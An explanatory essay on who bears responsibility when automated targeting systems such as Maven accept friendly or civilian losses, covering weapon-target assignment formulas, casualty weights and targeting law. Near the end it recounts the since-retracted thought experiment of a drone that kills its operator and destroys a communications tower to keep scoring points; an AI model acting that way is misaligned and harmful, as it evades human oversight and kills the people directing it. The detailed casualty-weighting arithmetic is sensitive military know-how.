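# Who is responsible when an automated targeting system accepts friendly-fire losses

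## Integrated targeting systems and the losses they can cause

Friendly fire is an attack that hits the attacker's own or allied forces. On 4 December 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an American aircraft brought down a US Air Force F-16 fighter near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and survived. Two days later US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, first attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft". Pitas and Lang (2026) report in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* that this assessment was preliminary and a full investigation was still under way.

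On the day of that statement, chief Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell announced that the Defense Department would stop using the term "friendly fire". When American or allied forces come under fire from their own side, the department will now call it "incorrect targeting" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) still used "friendly fire" for the same finding.

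It is unknown whether software had any part in the shot. Neither Central Command's statement, quoted at length in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026), nor Toropin's report mentions an automated system. Slayton adds that it is unclear whether anything struck the F-16 directly. *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that investigators' leading theory was a shot from a second F-16. Central Command mentioned a "highly dynamic operating environment" after several Iranian drone and missile threats. A crew in such conditions has little time to tell friend from foe, which would fit a human error, a software error or both.

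"Friendly fire" describes only who hit whom, while the Pentagon's newer term, "incorrect targeting", also implies that an error was the cause. A warship may have to stop a missile aimed at a crowded tanker while a friendly fighter is flying close to the missile's path. If the crew mistakes the fighter for a second missile and shoots it down, that is a mistaken loss, meaning harm that follows from an error. But the crew may know where the fighter is, see that the interceptor could hit it, and fire anyway because the missile would kill more people. If the interceptor then brings down the fighter, that is an accepted loss, meaning harm that someone foresaw as a risk and allowed because they judged the expected gain to be greater. The crew aimed at the right target, so "incorrect targeting" does not clearly describe this loss.

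Harm to civilians can also be an accepted loss or a mistaken one. Collateral damage, which is incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects from an attack on a military target, is an accepted loss when the attackers foresaw it. The loss is mistaken when attackers strike a family car that analysts took for a military vehicle.

A single shot can be both a mistake and an accepted risk. Identification is rarely certain, so someone has to decide how high the confidence must be before a crew or computer fires. Suppose the rule allows fire at 95 per cent confidence that an object is hostile. If a friendly aircraft is shot down under that rule, the individual shot is a mistake, but whoever chose the figure accepted that up to one in twenty such shots might be wrong. An inquiry that looked only at the crew's actions would miss that person's decision.

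### From sensor to strike

An integrated targeting system is software that combines data from many sensors and matches several kinds of weapon to targets. One of the best documented is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives enough detail to follow a target through the system. Soldiers call this process the kill chain, which Al-Monitor (2026) defines as running from initial detection to destruction.

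An integrated targeting system starts with sensor data, such as drone video, satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, software that recognises objects in images, find possible targets in the video and put a yellow box around each on the user's screen. Analysts are supposed to review and validate these labels. A wrong label that passes the review can lead to a mistaken loss.

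The system then places the detections on a single map with the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations. Previously, analysts moved between disconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that his people spent 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. A shared map removes much of that work, but one outdated position for a friendly unit can mislead everyone who uses it.

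The next stage is nomination, in which a user selects a detected object as a target. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now help with nomination. A former technology officer of Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can process thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action. CSIS reports that Anthropic's model Claude has powered these functions, and that the company and the Pentagon had a dispute in 2026 over contract terms that restricted Claude's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons.

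For a chosen target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. Public demonstrations show users comparing the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. The system would accept losses at this step if its ranking also counted the people each option puts at risk and set a casualty weight, a number for how much each expected casualty subtracts from a plan's score. CSIS mentions no such number. A ranking by time, distance and fuel alone would put the fastest option first whether or not friendly troops were near the target, and the user would have to notice them on the map.

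The user then approves the strike and orders it from the same screen. What a person still has to do after that depends on the customer. *Special Report*, Rozouvan's (2026) article for the defence publisher Janes, describes trials in which a soldier approved a target and passed it on by phone or tablet. Palantir's representatives said that once an operator approves, the software can complete the link from sensor to weapon. In one example, it sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. These are a supplier's accounts of its own product, but they show how a pilot could fire at a target that a network had found. Nothing public indicates that this happened on 4 December.

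Damage assessment, which Defense One (2026) lists among Maven's components, follows the strike. Users watch the sensor feeds to see what the weapon did. If it hit the wrong target, this may be the first chance anyone has to find out.

Militaries join these steps to speed up targeting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and roughly 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, or one every minute and a half on average. The average does not show how long anyone looked at each target, since many people work in parallel and may have prepared some strikes beforehand.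 CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rates that would let a reader check this.

### Systems in service and systems planned

Maven is already widely used. In September 2026, a Pentagon official put the number of users above 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). NATO's version reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*).

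The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System does a related job for air and missile defence. The U.S. Army's *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* describes the principle as "any sensor, best weapon". A radar in one place can guide an interceptor from another, whereas older batteries relied on their own equipment. The article traces the idea to a wish for one common air picture instead of several separate ones. Polish forces have the system in service and American forces are introducing it, according to Shephard's *Northrop Grumman pushing ahead with smaller Integrated Battle Command System*. Air defence can cause friendly losses because its crews look for hostile objects in a sky that their own aircraft also use. A common picture could spare a friendly aircraft that a lone battery would have misidentified, but it could also pass one sensor's error to every battery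 on the network.

Both systems belong to a larger plan, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which is meant to connect sensors and weapons across all the American services and their allies. *Defense Command and Control*, by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, stresses that the plan is a concept to guide investment, not a single system. Still, the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network.

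The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command is instead meant to get drones and other robotic weapons into service quickly and in large numbers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a headquarters with "service-like authorities", so that it could buy equipment as well as use it, though it needs legislation from Congress (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for a first working capability. The approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), which means making the enemy spend more than one's own side does. A force built on that principle expects to lose many of its own machines. Accepting the loss of a cheap drone raises no hard question of responsibility, but extending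 the same reasoning to people does.

### Who or what selects the target

The degree of human involvement between the software and the weapon affects who could be held responsible for a loss. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare these two kinds of system by their place in the targeting cycle. They divide the cycle into four phases: commanders set overall goals, staff identify targets and choose the means of attack, forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. In practice the phases overlap and repeat.

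A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or weapons to a person who decides. It can flag information, forecast what an enemy will do or propose a course of action. It can be used in all four phases, although Blanchard and Bruun think its use in setting high-level goals is still mostly an aspiration. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action, and it works only in the third phase. It does not have to contain AI, and some classifications count landmines as autonomous weapons.

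When an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something intervenes. When a decision-support system makes the same false identification, harm follows only if a person believes it and acts on it. That person is an imperfect safeguard, because people tend to trust an automated output over their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias. Blanchard and Bruun are writing about unintended harm, and so mostly about mistakes, but they observe that a design choice may cause a system to distort a user's assessment without any human error. They also point out that both kinds of system can require people to make targeting decisions as early as the design stage, such as which general types of object count as targets. An engineer or a procurement officer may therefore have influenced a shot that a soldier fires much later.

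Military writers say a human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each engagement, and "on the loop" when the system can engage by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The American Patriot air-defence missile, SIPRI's example, allows either arrangement. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target itself, and the operator is on the loop only if there is time to intervene. The same battery is therefore closer to a decision-support system in manual mode and to an autonomous weapon in auto-fire mode, which is why Blanchard and Bruun suggest classifying systems by how forces use them. CSIS describes Maven as keeping a human in the loop. Palantir's UK defence lead told Janes that this is still the case, but also that a military can automate targeting as far as it wants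 within the law.

### Five meanings of "responsible"

Several people may contribute to one loss: the engineer who wrote the ranking, the officer who chose its settings, the commander who put it to use, and the operator who approved the shot. The question of who is responsible can have up to five meanings. A person is morally responsible if they deserve blame for what happened. They are criminally responsible if a court can convict and punish them for an offence, which usually requires proof of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Disciplinary responsibility lets an armed force reprimand, demote or dismiss a member who failed in a duty, even if no crime occurred. Civil responsibility, or liability, requires a person, company or public body to compensate those it harmed. State responsibility makes a country answerable under international law for wrongful acts of its organs, including its armed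 forces.

The answers can differ. Suppose the officer on the imaginary warship made every check that time allowed and still mistook the fighter for a missile. The officer might deserve no blame and have committed no crime, but could still lose command. If the fighter belonged to an ally, that ally might demand reparation from the officer's state, whatever happened to the officer.

Toropin and Slayton both discuss the F-16 alongside other mistaken losses: the three American F-15s shot down by friendly fire early in the Iran war and the Navy F/A-18 that an American warship shot down in December 2024. Neither account describes software that included expected friendly deaths in its calculation and proceeded because a larger expected gain outweighed them. No such trade has been publicly confirmed in these shootdowns. One could exist elsewhere without outsiders knowing, since armed forces seldom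 publish how their software scores a plan. For now, the question of responsibility for accepted friendly losses is about what these systems could do if someone set them to make that trade.

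## How a weapon-assignment algorithm comes to accept losses

Software can trade lives for a target only if it can score plans. The usual scoring method comes from weapon-target assignment, the mathematical problem of allotting weapons to targets for the best expected result. *Real-Time Heuristic Algorithms for the Static Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* (Kline, 2017) traces the problem to a 1958 paper by Alan Manne, who built on a talk Merrill Flood gave the year before. Most of the literature deals with defense, where the weapons are interceptors and the targets are incoming missiles. Some researchers use the same mathematics to plan attacks, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*.

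### The standard problem

Each target has a value, which in air defence reflects the damage it could do, and each weapon has some probability of destroying each target. Suppose two weapons with kill probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 fire at the same target, and that one weapon's miss does not make the other's more likely. The target survives only if both miss, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04. If the target is worth 100, its expected surviving value is 4. The algorithm adds up this figure for all the targets and looks for the assignment with the smallest total:

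minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon i destroys it. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i fires at target j and 0 otherwise. Π multiplies the miss probabilities of the weapons sent against one target, and Σ sums the results over all targets. A further condition keeps the plan within the number of weapons available.

This formula does not count harm to anyone nearby. Another shot can only lower the total or leave it unchanged, so holding a weapon back never improves the result. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* that the basic version fires everything available, which no real force does because weapons cost money. The basic version would also fire everything if friendly troops were beside the target, because their deaths would not change the total.

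Finding the best assignment is difficult because the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of weapons and targets. If 20 weapons can each fire at any one of 20 targets, there are 20²⁰ plans, or about 10²⁶. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that no known method solves every case without the computing time growing very rapidly with the size of the problem. As late as 2007, Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues wrote in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* that no exact method could solve even a case of 20 weapons and 20 targets.

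Designers therefore turned to heuristics, quick methods that find a good plan without guaranteeing the best one. A common heuristic assigns each weapon in turn to the target where it adds the most. A heuristic that Kline developed came within 6 per cent of the best result on small problems and took about 0.03 seconds on some of the largest in the literature. A crew under missile attack needs a good plan before impact, even if it isn't the best one. But a heuristic may overlook a plan that destroys the same targets at less risk to friendly troops.

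Exact methods have since become much faster. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) solved problems in seconds that had taken hours, and handled 10,000 weapons and targets on a laptop. Pytlak and colleagues ran a version of this method on an ordinary computer and solved a problem with 400 weapons and 400 targets in about half a second.

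Those times are for the static problem, in which the planner knows every target at the start. In battle, new targets appear and some shots miss. A complete plan for this dynamic problem has to cover every combination of targets that might still be alive at each stage, and 20 targets make more than a million combinations. Pytlak and colleagues instead plan several stages ahead, carry out only the first, observe the result and plan again. Speed also makes it possible to leave the operator out. *Heterogeneous Defensive Naval Weapon Assignment to Swarming Threats in Real-Time* (Laird, 2016) describes a decision aid for warships that pairs weapons with threats in two or three seconds and could run with or without an operator in the loop.

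### Putting people into the calculation

In *Minimization of Collateral Damage in Airdrops and Airstrikes* (2012), Dillenburger, then a US Air Force major, sets out the main ways to make an algorithm count harm. Dillenburger models a planned air strike on one military target with other buildings around it. One function gives the expected damage to the target for each possible aimpoint. Another multiplies the expected damage to each other object by a value that planners assign to it, then adds up the results. Dillenburger describes these values as typically subjective.

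The simplest approach is a weighted penalty, which subtracts the harm from the gain. In one of Dillenburger's examples, damage to the target counts three times as much as damage to the surrounding objects. The highest-scoring aimpoint then has an expected damage of 0.69 to the target, where 1 would be complete destruction, and 1.41 to the other objects combined. Under this scoring, more than one building's worth of expected collateral damage is acceptable for a strike that may well leave the target standing.

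A planner can instead set a limit on expected harm that must not be exceeded, however great the gain, and then do as much damage to the target as that limit permits, though the target may survive. Dillenburger also considers the reverse, which is to require, say, 90 per cent lethality and then reduce collateral damage as far as that allows, in which case no amount of collateral damage would stop the strike.

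The algorithm can also treat harm as a separate objective instead of combining it with the gain. It then produces a list of plans, called the Pareto frontier, in which any further reduction in harm would mean less damage to the target. A person chooses from the list and can see how much harm and how much damage to the target each plan involves. This suits a strike planned days ahead, but an air-defence crew with seconds to act cannot study a list of trade-offs. Models can also mix these approaches. *Constrained multi-objective weapon target assignment for area targets* (2019) makes low collateral damage and low use of resources its two objectives, and sets a damage threshold as a constraint.

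Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, accounts for the price of ammunition by subtracting it from the score, treating it as a second objective or capping it with a budget. If the price of each shot is replaced with the casualties expected from it, multiplied by a casualty weight, the same algebra penalizes the loss of lives instead of money.

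Models that account for risks to friendly forces already exist. *Quick Collateral Damage Estimation Based on Weapons Assigned to Targets* (Bogdanowicz and Patel, 2015), a paper from a US Army weapons research centre, calculates the chance that a given assignment of weapons to targets would kill a given number of friendly or neutral assets. The method uses the weapons' lethality and the location of everyone in the area. It takes milliseconds for up to eight assets, with an error well below 1 per cent if the locations are correct.

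In *Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage*, Bogdanowicz, Tolano and Patel (2016) went on to build such harm into the choice of weapons. Their algorithm reduces collateral damage and overkill, meaning more force than the desired effect needs. They concluded that the reduction in collateral damage more than made up for the extra overkill, but that depends on how much weight collateral damage is given relative to overkill. None of this work shows that a fielded system weighs casualties, but researchers inside the US military have published methods for doing so.

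Engineers may set the weights quite informally. In *Multi-Objective Cost Function for Mid-Course Target Assignment in Air-Defense Cooperative Guidance*, Ostermann, Autenrieb and Schwarz combine the safety of protected assets with two other goals in a weighted sum. They tuned the weights by hand as a first approach and plan a systematic method later. This is normal for a research prototype, but if the same code went into service, an engineer's early setting could determine how much someone's life counts against the other goals.

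Software can also relax hard limits. The solver that Ostermann and colleagues use cannot handle prohibitions directly, so they give a forbidden pairing of interceptor and target an infinite penalty. If the prohibitions would leave an interceptor with no target, extra code relaxes them. These prohibitions concern interceptors that would arrive too slowly, not casualties, but the code would relax a casualty limit written the same way just when every remaining option was dangerous.

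Even the estimate of harm depends on choices that look purely technical. Dillenburger compared four formulas for how damage falls off with distance from an explosion, all with the same lethal range and accuracy. The crudest treats everything inside a fixed radius as destroyed and everything outside as untouched. Its estimates of damage to the target were much higher than those of the other three, and its estimates of collateral risk were much lower. An engineer who chose that formula would make a strike look safer without changing the casualty weight.

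### A worked example: one launcher, two weapons

In a hypothetical case, an enemy rocket launcher worth 100 points is close to friendly troops. Rockets have a 0.9 probability of destroying it and would cause an expected 0.40 casualties among those troops, or an average of four in every ten such strikes. An armed drone has a 0.6 probability of destroying it and would cause an expected 0.05 casualties. Using both raises the kill probability to 0.96 and the expected casualties to 0.45. A plan's score is 100 times its kill probability, minus the casualty weight times its expected casualties.

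| Plan | Kill probability | Expected own casualties | Score at weight 50 | Score at weight 100 | Score at weight 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets and drone | 0.96 | 0.45 | **73.5** | 51 | −579 |
| Rockets alone | 0.90 | 0.40 | 70 | 50 | −510 |
| Drone alone | 0.60 | 0.05 | 57.5 | **55** | −15 |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

At a weight of 50, firing both weapons scores highest. Adding the rockets to the drone gains 36 points but raises expected casualties by 0.40, so the algorithm fires both as long as the weight is below 36 ÷ 0.40, or 90 points per casualty. Between 90 and 1,200, it sends the drone alone. Above 1,200, the penalty for the drone's 0.05 expected casualties exceeds the 60 points it gains, and the algorithm holds fire.

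Suppose the launcher begins to threaten a headquarters, and a staff officer doubles the launcher's value to 200. Adding the rockets now gains 72 points, so the casualty weight above which the algorithm sends the drone alone rises from 90 to 180. At a casualty weight of 100, the algorithm previously sent only the drone, but now it fires both weapons. Expected casualties among the friendly troops rise ninefold, from 0.05 to 0.45. The officer may not know that raising the target's priority also halved the weight of a soldier's life relative to the launcher.

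Software might make such changes without an officer. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which proposes a large language model for weapon assignment, scores each target partly on its "contextual mission relevance", such as how close it is to defended assets. If software updates scores like these during a battle, the losses the algorithm will accept to hit a target can change even though the casualty weight stays the same.

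A hard limit of 0.10 expected casualties prevents this. It rules out both plans that use rockets, whatever the launcher is worth, and leaves the drone as the only way to attack. But with a limit alone, expected casualties within that limit don't affect the choice of plan. Given a new plan with 0.61 kill probability and 0.10 expected casualties, an algorithm with no casualty weight would choose it over the drone, doubling the risk to the troops to raise the kill probability by one percentage point. A designer who wants to avoid that needs a casualty weight as well as a limit.

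Requirements for success can override either safeguard. Norkin's model lets planners require that particular targets be destroyed with near certainty. If a commander required a kill probability of at least 0.80 here, the drone alone would no longer qualify, and the rockets would fire however heavily casualties were weighted. If the 0.10 limit also applied, no plan would be permissible, so someone would have to decide beforehand which condition to relax.

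If civilians were near the launcher, the arithmetic would be the same, but the legal rule of proportionality would also limit which attacks a force could carry out.

### When the target may be friendly

The launcher was certainly hostile, but when a target's identity is in doubt, an algorithm may have to weigh the risk of shooting a friend against the risk of letting an enemy through.

Suppose a radar track is heading for a crowded ship. If it is a missile and the ship's crew holds fire, 300 people die. If it is a friendly aircraft and the crew fires, the two people aboard the aircraft die. Let p be the probability that the track is hostile. The expected number of deaths is 300p if the crew holds fire and 2(1 − p) if it fires. Firing therefore leads to fewer expected deaths once p is greater than 2/302, about 0.7 per cent.

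A system set to minimise expected deaths would therefore fire at tracks that were almost certainly friendly. If 100 such tracks each have a 1 per cent chance of being a missile, then on average firing at all of them kills 198 friendly aircrew, while holding fire kills 300 people on the ships. Firing saves 102 lives, but 99 of the 100 shots are at friendly aircraft. The earlier rule, which allowed fire only at 95 per cent confidence, makes sense only if a wrong shot is 19 times as bad as a missed missile.

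The 0.7 per cent figure depends on several assumptions:

- Every death counts equally, and nothing else counts. Losing the aircraft does not weaken the ship's defence, and other pilots do not start avoiding the area for fear of their own side.
- The crew has one chance to decide, with no time for a radio call.
- A missile that the crew lets through always kills 300 people. No decoy, evasive turn or other ship stops it.
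- The estimate of p is accurate.

The threshold stays the same even if the interceptor sometimes misses, provided it is as likely to hit an aircraft as a missile, because the hit rate then cancels out.

Accuracy is probably the hardest of these conditions to meet, because the threshold is so low that an error of less than one percentage point can lead to the wrong decision. If the software reports a 1 per cent chance of a missile when the true figure is 0.1 per cent, the rule is to fire, even though firing would cause about two expected deaths and holding fire would cause 0.3.

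More time to decide also changes which action is best. Dillenburger modelled ground fighting in which observers are unsure whether the people they see are enemies, and can shoot, leave or accept a penalty to look again. The best policy depended on the quality of the intelligence and the weight given to each kind of error. Rushed decisions account for most of the civilian harm in Dillenburger's sources. In Afghanistan in 2007 and 2008, 33 of 35 air strikes that caused civilian casualties were unplanned strikes in support of troops already in contact with the enemy.

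Holding fire can also kill one's own side. On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, killing three US soldiers and wounding more than 40. Early news reports, citing US officials, said the base's defenders may have mistaken it for an American drone returning at about the same time. Other early accounts suggested it had flown too low for them to detect. If the defenders did mistake it for their own, their error was the opposite of friendly fire. A designer who demands near certainty before every shot protects friendly aircraft but should expect more attacks to get through.

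### What integration adds

Connecting sensors and weapons changes both how often identification errors happen and how much damage each one does. Suppose three batteries each rely on their own radar, and each has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a passing friendly aircraft for a missile. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one battery makes the mistake is about 14 per cent. If all three share one track with the same error rate, the chance falls to 5 per cent.

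But with integration, one false identification reaches every shooter. An aircraft facing one interceptor with a kill probability of 0.7 survives three times in ten. If the algorithm assigns an interceptor from each battery, the aircraft survives fewer than three times in a hundred. On these figures, integration still lowers the aircraft's overall chance of being shot down from about 10 per cent to about 5. That advantage disappears if the shared track is wrong more than about 10 per cent of the time.

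A limit on the harm each weapon may cause can fail when several weapons act together. Suppose a rule allows each weapon up to 0.10 expected friendly casualties, and the algorithm sends five weapons at 0.08 each. Every shot complies with the rule, but the combined attack carries 0.40 expected casualties. If ships shared their weapons through a network, as Laird suggests they could, five captains might each approve a shot at 0.08 without seeing the total. The total could also build up over time if a system drew up a new plan every few seconds and started each one with a fresh allowance. To prevent this, the limit has to cover the whole operation, and the software has to keep a running count of expected casualties.

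Weapons can also interfere with each other, but the standard formula multiplies their miss probabilities as if each weapon flew alone. *Tomahawk Deconfliction* (Pollack, Ferguson and Chrysostomou, 1997) describes how this assumption failed for the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile. Planners had relied on what they called the "Big Sky-Little Missile" theory, that two missiles would almost never be in the same place at once. A new version with satellite navigation followed its planned route more closely, so missiles sharing a route became more likely to collide.

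Any two missiles could collide, and 20 missiles make 190 pairs. Pollack and colleagues found that the chance of at least one collision could exceed 10 per cent when missiles shared a long route without a fixed arrival time. Improving one part of the system had created this danger, and testing a single missile would not have revealed it. The eventual solution was software that shifted each missile's route slightly, which the Navy first used in combat over Bosnia in September 1995. Later researchers made the problem part of the assignment calculation itself, as in *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019).

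### What the objective leaves out

*Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) argues that advanced assignment algorithms minimise collateral damage by allocating weapons better and increasing precision. Better allocation may well reduce harm as a side effect, since a force that wastes fewer shots has fewer chances to hit the wrong thing. But if two plans destroy the same targets and only one endangers a friendly patrol, an algorithm whose objective and constraints don't account for the patrol will pick the safer plan only by chance.

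Recent models still leave out harm to civilians and friendly forces. In *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence*, Starý, Marek and Bilinová (2026) score each pairing of interceptor and threat on the chance of interception, the time remaining and cost efficiency. In their simulations, using this score raised the expected number of threats destroyed by 10.7 per cent compared with a rule that engages the closest threat first. The score has no term for debris falling on a town or for a friendly aircraft in the interceptor's path.

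The user can choose between profiles named Aggressive, Balanced and Sustainable. Cost efficiency gets a weight of 0.1 in the Aggressive profile and 0.4 in the Sustainable one. An officer could easily think that "Aggressive" means accepting more risk to lives, when the setting mainly gives less weight to saving money. The model is a proof of concept and does not need a casualty term, but a system for use near friendly forces would need one.

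Leaving casualties out has the same effect as setting their weight to zero. In the launcher example, a weight of zero means firing both weapons, with 0.45 expected casualties, even though no one had to enter the zero or defend it.

A well-known story about a military drone is an extreme example of such an omission. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone trained to destroy air-defence missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each strike, but the drone earned points only for destroying sites. When the operator refused a strike, the drone killed the operator. After further training penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets reported this as a real simulation, but the Air Force denied running one, and Hamilton then said he had misspoken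 and had been describing a thought experiment.

The story is therefore not evidence of how any actual drone has behaved, but its reasoning is sound. If the score rewards only destroyed sites, the operator's life has no value in it and the operator's refusal is an obstacle to raising it. A penalty for killing the operator fixes the one omission the designer noticed but leaves the tower unprotected. The assignment algorithms described here have far less freedom because they only match weapons to targets from their lists. They could not assign a weapon to an operator unless someone listed the operator as a target, but they could still assign rockets to a launcher with a friendly squad beside it.

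## What targeting law says about civilian and friendly losses

If civilians live near the rocket launcher in the worked example, a commander has to satisfy the law as well as the formula. The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, warring parties must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage. The launcher qualifies, but the house beside it does not unless the enemy is also using the house.

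The attackers may sometimes strike the launcher even if they expect to kill people in the house. Article 51(5)(b) sets the limit, which lawyers call proportionality. It prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no number for "excessive". The test depends on what the attackers could expect beforehand, so a strike can be unlawful even if, by luck, nobody dies.

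Under Article 57, the people who plan an attack or decide to launch it must also take every feasible step to confirm that its target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and when several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A high score does not satisfy these duties. If the rockets in the example threatened civilians instead of soldiers, the planners would have to consider whether using the drone alone was a feasible way to do less harm, even if firing both weapons scored highest.

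The United States signed the Protocol but did not ratify it, according to Just Security's *Assessing the DoD Law of War Manual's Approach to Treaties and Customary International Law*. Schoettler explains that a country outside the treaty may have to turn to customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law. The US Law of War Manual includes distinction and proportionality among its principles, so American commanders face broadly the same tests.

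The Protocol requires attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. The first edition of the US manual, from 2015, denied that customary law contained such a presumption, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The July 2023 revision adopted certain presumptions for cases of doubt.

### Why friendly soldiers are not in the count

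The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) covers only civilian deaths, injuries to civilians and damage to civilian objects. Under Article 50, members of the armed forces are not civilians. If the rockets would cause 0.40 expected casualties among friendly soldiers and none among civilians, the expected harm under the proportionality rule is therefore zero. A friendly-fire death is not in itself a breach of targeting law, whether someone accepted the risk or made a mistake. Article 49 supports this reading, since it defines attacks as acts of violence "against the adversary".

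Article 52 probably does not make a friendly fighter a civilian object. One could argue that it does, because the article classes everything that is not a military objective as a civilian object, and a side gains nothing by destroying its own fighter. But that reading would also make every friendly tank a civilian object, which the drafters can hardly have meant. Even if a court accepted it, only the aircraft would count as a civilian loss, because the pilot would still not be a civilian.

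Some people on the attacker's own side do count in the legal calculation, because the treaty's definition of a civilian does not depend on nationality and includes contractors and war correspondents who accompany a force without belonging to it. A targeting system that marks everyone at a base as "friendly" would leave these civilians out.

Military criminal law may still punish whoever fired, and soldiers or their families may have claims against the state, but these matters fall outside targeting law.

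International law sometimes protects fighters from their own side. Prosecutors charged Bosco Ntaganda, a militia commander in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, over the rape and sexual slavery of child soldiers. The International Criminal Court's *Ntaganda case* (2017) summarises the defence's argument that members of an armed group cannot commit these war crimes against other members of the same group. The appeals judges rejected that argument on 15 June 2017. They held that a force's own members can be victims of these two crimes if the conduct took place in the context of an armed conflict and was associated with it (International Criminal Court, 2017).

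The judges relied partly on the First and Second Geneva Conventions, which protect the wounded, sick and shipwrecked of every force, including the attacker's own. The Third and Fourth do not apply to what combatants do to people on their own side. Opinio Juris' *ICC Appeals Chamber Says A War Crime Does Not Have to Violate IHL* (2017) quotes this part of the judgment with approval. According to International Justice Monitor, the judges also reasoned that the law of war protects vulnerable people in general and governs what the warring parties do to each other. The 2017 ruling settled only the court's jurisdiction, and the court convicted Ntaganda in 2019.

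The ruling does not cover ordinary friendly fire. Rape and sexual slavery are never a lawful means to a military end, whoever the victim is, but shooting at an incoming missile is lawful. A friendly pilot hit accidentally by the interceptor was also not already wounded or in the shooters' power. The judges' reasoning would be more relevant if a commander ordered fire on his own side's wounded soldiers to prevent their capture, because the First Geneva Convention prohibits violence against the wounded.

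### Verifying a target that a machine selects

An operator who launches an autonomous weapon may know only what type of target it will look for, so it is hard to say when anyone verifies the target. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) divides verification into four tasks. The attacker gathers information, judges how reliable it is, decides whether the object legally counts as a military objective, and confirms that the object about to be hit is the one they checked.

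Sari's argument rests on the wording of Article 57, which requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked". An attacker can know that rocket launchers in general are lawful targets without knowing whether the vehicle on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. When an operator activates a weapon to search an area for launchers, there is no particular vehicle to check yet. The duty to verify therefore continues until someone or something has identified the actual target.

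Weapons differ in how much of the target checking they automate. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area, detects radar signals and compares them with a library of hostile air-defence radars. Its operators make the legal judgement in advance by choosing which radars to include, and the weapon then does most of the checking. This is a fairly simple case because the signal that reveals the radar also makes it a lawful target.

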